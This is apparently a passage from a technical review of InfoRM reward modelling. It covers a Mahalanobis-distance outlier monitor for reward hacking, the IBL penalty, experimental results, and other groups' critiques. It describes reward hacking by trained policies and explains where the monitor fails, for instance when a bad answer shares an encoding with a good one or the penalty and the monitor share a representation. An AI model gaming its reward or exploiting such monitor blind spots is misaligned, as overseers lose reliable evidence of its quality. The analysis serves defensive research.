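Training stops if a change is more than 10 times the average of the earlier changes. If the first four changes are 10, 5, 13 and 8, their average is 9, so a fifth change of 95 stops the run. The developer then goes back to the checkpoint before the jump. The first evaluation has no earlier changes to average, so the code has to skip the test there.

The rule catches sudden changes much better than gradual ones. If every change were twice as large as the one before, training would continue until the eleventh evaluation, when the change would be 1,024 times the first. A steady drift would never stop the run. Because the rule uses the absolute size of the change, a sudden return towards the starting policy would also trigger it. Using a fixed upper limit on the index alongside the ratio would catch slow drift.

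The published pseudocode can also understate the effect of outliers. DBSCAN implementations usually give all isolated points one shared label, and the pseudocode treats every label as a cluster. Outliers scattered in opposite directions would then have a centre near the middle of the normal answers and add little to the index. Treating each isolated answer as its own cluster fixes this.

### The Mahalanobis outlier measure

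The 2025 measure uses no clusters and scores each answer separately. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how unusual a point is relative to the normal spread in each direction:

D(z) = √[ (z − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − m) ]

Here m is the average encoding of the starting policy's answers and V is the covariance matrix of those encodings. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. When Miao and colleagues compared three distances on Llama2-7B, only D clearly separated the answers GPT-4 had labelled as hacked from the rest. The two groups overlapped heavily under ordinary distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all answers.

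If the starting encodings are Gaussian with K dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. Its mean is K and its standard deviation is √(2K). This gives a test:

1. Encode answers from the starting policy and compute m and V.
2. Encode the trained policy's answers to the same kinds of prompt and compute D² for each.
3. Flag an answer if a normal one would have so large a D² less than 1% of the time.
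4. Report the share of flagged answers, which the researchers call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

For K = 128, a normal answer has an average D² of 128, and the cut-off at the 1% level is about 168. About 1% of normal answers exceed it, so an unchanged policy should have an MOP of about 1%. In the experiments, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply for standard reward models. It was lowest for InfoRM and its extension.

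#### The cut-off in practice

The 1% figure depends on an accurate estimate of the covariance matrix, which has 8,256 distinct entries in 128 dimensions. If the data are Gaussian and m and V are estimated from 1,000 answers, about 14% of new answers from the same unchanged policy would exceed the threshold of 168. With 10,000 answers, about 1.4% would. A developer who used 1,000 answers and expected 1% could mistake estimation error for reward hacking.

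Real encodings may not be Gaussian either. Miao and colleagues discard samples whose Mahalanobis distance is too large, so that the rest look more Gaussian. But this removes the evidence that would show the assumption was wrong. If the starting policy produces some unusual answers, filtering them out of the reference set makes similar answers look suspicious later.

Before the test, they also apply a mapping to the encodings that is intended to preserve local structure and make hacked answers stand out more. The number of dimensions after this mapping determines the cut-off, so mapping to two dimensions would lower it from 168 to 9.2. If a developer fits the mapping to answers from both policies, it may also exaggerate the difference between the two sets of answers.

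A simpler calibration that avoids most of these problems is to set aside some of the starting policy's answers, compute their distances using m and V estimated from the rest, and use the 99th percentile of those distances as the cut-off. This works for any distribution and any mapping, as long as the mapping is fixed beforehand.

#### Small shifts that affect every answer

Testing answers one at a time in 128 dimensions also makes the measure insensitive to a small change shared by all of them. Suppose training moves every encoding by 3 standard deviations in a single direction, perhaps because all the answers have become longer. That adds only 9 to D², which normally averages 128 with a standard deviation of 16, so only about 4% of answers would be flagged. A shift of 5 standard deviations would flag about 21%, and flagging most of them takes a shift of 8.

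The average encoding shows such a shift much sooner. With 1,000 answers, its standard error in any one direction is about 0.03 standard deviations. The distance between the two policies' average encodings is worth logging alongside the share of outliers.

The dimensions that a bottleneck switches off, which may be most of them, cause a different problem. If the developer samples z, each of these dimensions adds pure noise to D², which hides changes in the useful ones. If the developer uses the mean μ instead, a switched-off dimension barely varies, so the Mahalanobis distance magnifies tiny differences in it. Dropping the dimensions whose KL is almost zero before computing the distance would avoid both effects.

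### Penalising the distance during training

The same distance can be part of the reward. Miao and colleagues call this information bottleneck latent regularisation, or IBL:

maximise E[r(x) − γ D(z)]

The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. The recommended value is 0.1, the largest in the listed search. The program computes m and V once, before reinforcement learning starts. Unlike the policy KL penalty, IBL needs no reference model during training, because the reward model already computes z. IBL also lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the encoding stays in a familiar region.

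At γ = 0.1 and K = 128, a typical answer loses about 1.13 points of reward, and one at the outlier cut-off loses 1.30. An answer at twice the typical distance loses 2.26. The penalty therefore varies little among ordinary answers but is much larger for extreme ones.

#### The argument from pessimism

The researchers justify IBL as a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning, which maximises the lowest reward consistent with the data. Suppose the score is linear, r = wᵀz, and the true weights w lie in a region around the estimate ŵ:

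(w − ŵ)ᵀ V (w − ŵ) ≤ B

For one answer, the lowest possible score is then

ŵᵀz − √B √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z)

Measuring z from the average m instead of from zero turns the second term into the IBL penalty, with γ = √B. The penalty is largest in directions where the starting answers vary little, because the comparisons contain little evidence about the weights in those directions.

The equivalence isn't exact. InfoRM's decoder is a small neural network, not a linear function. The derivation also treats the two answers in a comparison as independent, although they respond to the same prompt. Finally, the pessimistic objective uses one worst-case set of weights for the whole policy, but the derivation uses a separate worst-case set for each answer and treats the results as equal, which they aren't in general. This affects the penalty, because with a single set of weights it depends on how far the *average*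 encoding has moved.

At γ = 0.1, the uniform shift of 3 standard deviations would add 0.30 to the penalty in the single-set version, but only about 0.04 in IBL. IBL is more pessimistic overall, but it puts a smaller penalty on a drift shared by all answers, and it also penalises variety.

#### Results with IBL

The next table shows each lead (wins minus losses), averaged over the four language models and the two test sets of each kind. The figures come from the win rates in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*.

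| Comparison | Lead on helpfulness sets | Lead on harmlessness sets |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM vs standard with KL penalty | 45 | 2 |
| InfoRM with IBL vs standard with KL penalty | 51 | 23 |
| InfoRM with IBL vs InfoRM | 6 | 22 |
| InfoRM with IBL vs InfoRM with KL penalty | 34 | 7 |

IBL helped most where plain InfoRM was weakest. With it, InfoRM beat the KL-penalised standard model in all sixteen tests, including the four that plain InfoRM had lost. Its answers were also shorter. When reinforcement learning used twice as many helpfulness prompts, IBL helped less, increasing the margin of wins over losses by 2 points on helpfulness and 9 on harmlessness.

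An ordinary KL penalty on an InfoRM policy does nearly as well as IBL on harmlessness prompts, but IBL leads by 34 points on helpfulness prompts. The researchers attribute this gap to the KL penalty restricting the policy's choice of each token. Another possible reason is that the same KL weight applies to both kinds of prompt, and a weight strong enough to prevent excessive refusals may be too strong for ordinary questions. The researchers chose the weight by hand from eight candidates between 0.0001 and 1.

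The last comparison also gives indirect evidence that the bottleneck helps even when a KL penalty is used. InfoRM with IBL beat the standard model with a KL penalty by 51 and 23 points, but beat InfoRM with a KL penalty by only 34 and 7, so the KL-penalised InfoRM policy did better against the same opponent than the KL-penalised standard one. A direct match between these two would be the cleanest test of the bottleneck, since both have the penalty that developers commonly use. Win rates against a common opponent are weaker evidence because a judge's preferences may not be consistent across pairs.

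### When the monitor and the reward share a representation

IBL lowers a policy's reward for answers with a large D, and the outlier measure counts those same answers. A low count after training with IBL shows that the penalty reduced large values of D, but it is no longer independent evidence that the answers are good. GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence for IBL, although GPT-4 also supplied the labels that motivated the method.

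Plain InfoRM has a milder version of this problem. Its score and the monitor both depend on an answer only through z, so a bad answer with the same encoding as a good one gets the same high score and the same low distance. The monitor is most independent when the policy was trained on a different reward model, as in the standard runs. A low outlier count is therefore less reassuring when the policy was trained on InfoRM.

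The opposite error is also possible, because a shift in the encodings may be an improvement. With a linear decoder, raising the average score by 3 standard deviations of the starting policy's scores requires moving the average encoding by a Mahalanobis distance of at least 3. Useful progress and reward hacking both involve such a move, so the distance alone can't distinguish them. If the starting policy is poor at something, its answers are also a bad standard for what counts as normal.

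A second signal from outside the reward model would help. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by the same research group, measures activations in the policy's own final layer. For each token, the energy loss is the sum of the absolute values entering the layer minus the sum leaving it:

energy loss = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

The average of this quantity over a response rises gradually during reinforcement learning, and the researchers associate an excessive rise with reward hacking. It doesn't use InfoRM's encodings, so it could serve as a partial check on a policy trained with IBL. It could no longer do so if a developer penalised it too. Neither signal replaces reading a sample of flagged and unflagged answers or checking the facts in them.

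### Tests by other groups

The strongest evidence against InfoRM comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answers. Policies trained on InfoRM unexpectedly became less accurate. The table shows the detailed results from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, averaged over three runs. GSM8K contains school problems and MATH contains competition problems. The second column is the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from these two sources, and the others are the trained policy's accuracy.

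| Reward model | Accuracy on comparisons | GSM8K | MATH | Five unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 80.4% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 85.5% | 50.1% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 71.0% | 24.9% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 91.8% | 56.1% | 89.6% |

InfoRM was 1.8 points less accurate than the standard model on comparisons, but its policy solved half as many MATH problems. During training, its predicted reward diverged sharply from the policy's true accuracy, which is reward hacking by the usual definition. The standard deviation across runs was 1.6 points on MATH, so an unlucky seed doesn't explain the result. A poor choice of β might explain it, since the researchers were testing a competing method and had less reason to tune InfoRM. Either way, a bottleneck does not reliably prevent reward hacking. GPT-4's three criteria would also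 miss a concise solution with a wrong answer.

The same group's dialogue experiments are more favourable to InfoRM. They trained policies from Qwen2.5-7B and used another language model, Qwen3-Max, as the judge. On Anthropic's prompts, the CausalRM policy beat the standard policy 54.8% to 12.1% and the InfoRM policy 45.5% to 16.9%. On unfamiliar prompts, it beat the standard policy 51.3% to 16.1% and the InfoRM policy 38.7% to 19.5%. The InfoRM policy lost by less than the standard policy on both sets of prompts, which indirectly supports Miao and colleagues' dialogue results with a different group and a different judge.

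Other comparisons found smaller benefits or none. In Li and colleagues' tests of DIR, which penalises named biases, the InfoRM policies scored about the same on average as their starting models. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that when a bias accompanies better answers, InfoRM slows the bias's growth during reinforcement learning but doesn't stop it, and the answers improve less.

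All of these experiments trained policies with at most 8 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger models, which Miao and colleagues leave to future work. A larger reward model might rely less on shortcuts and so gain less from a bottleneck, which would fit the shrinking gains on RewardBench. A more capable policy, however, might find weaknesses that these small ones missed. Miao and colleagues also call for a faster monitor, because theirs has to generate answers to a test set before it can detect a problem.
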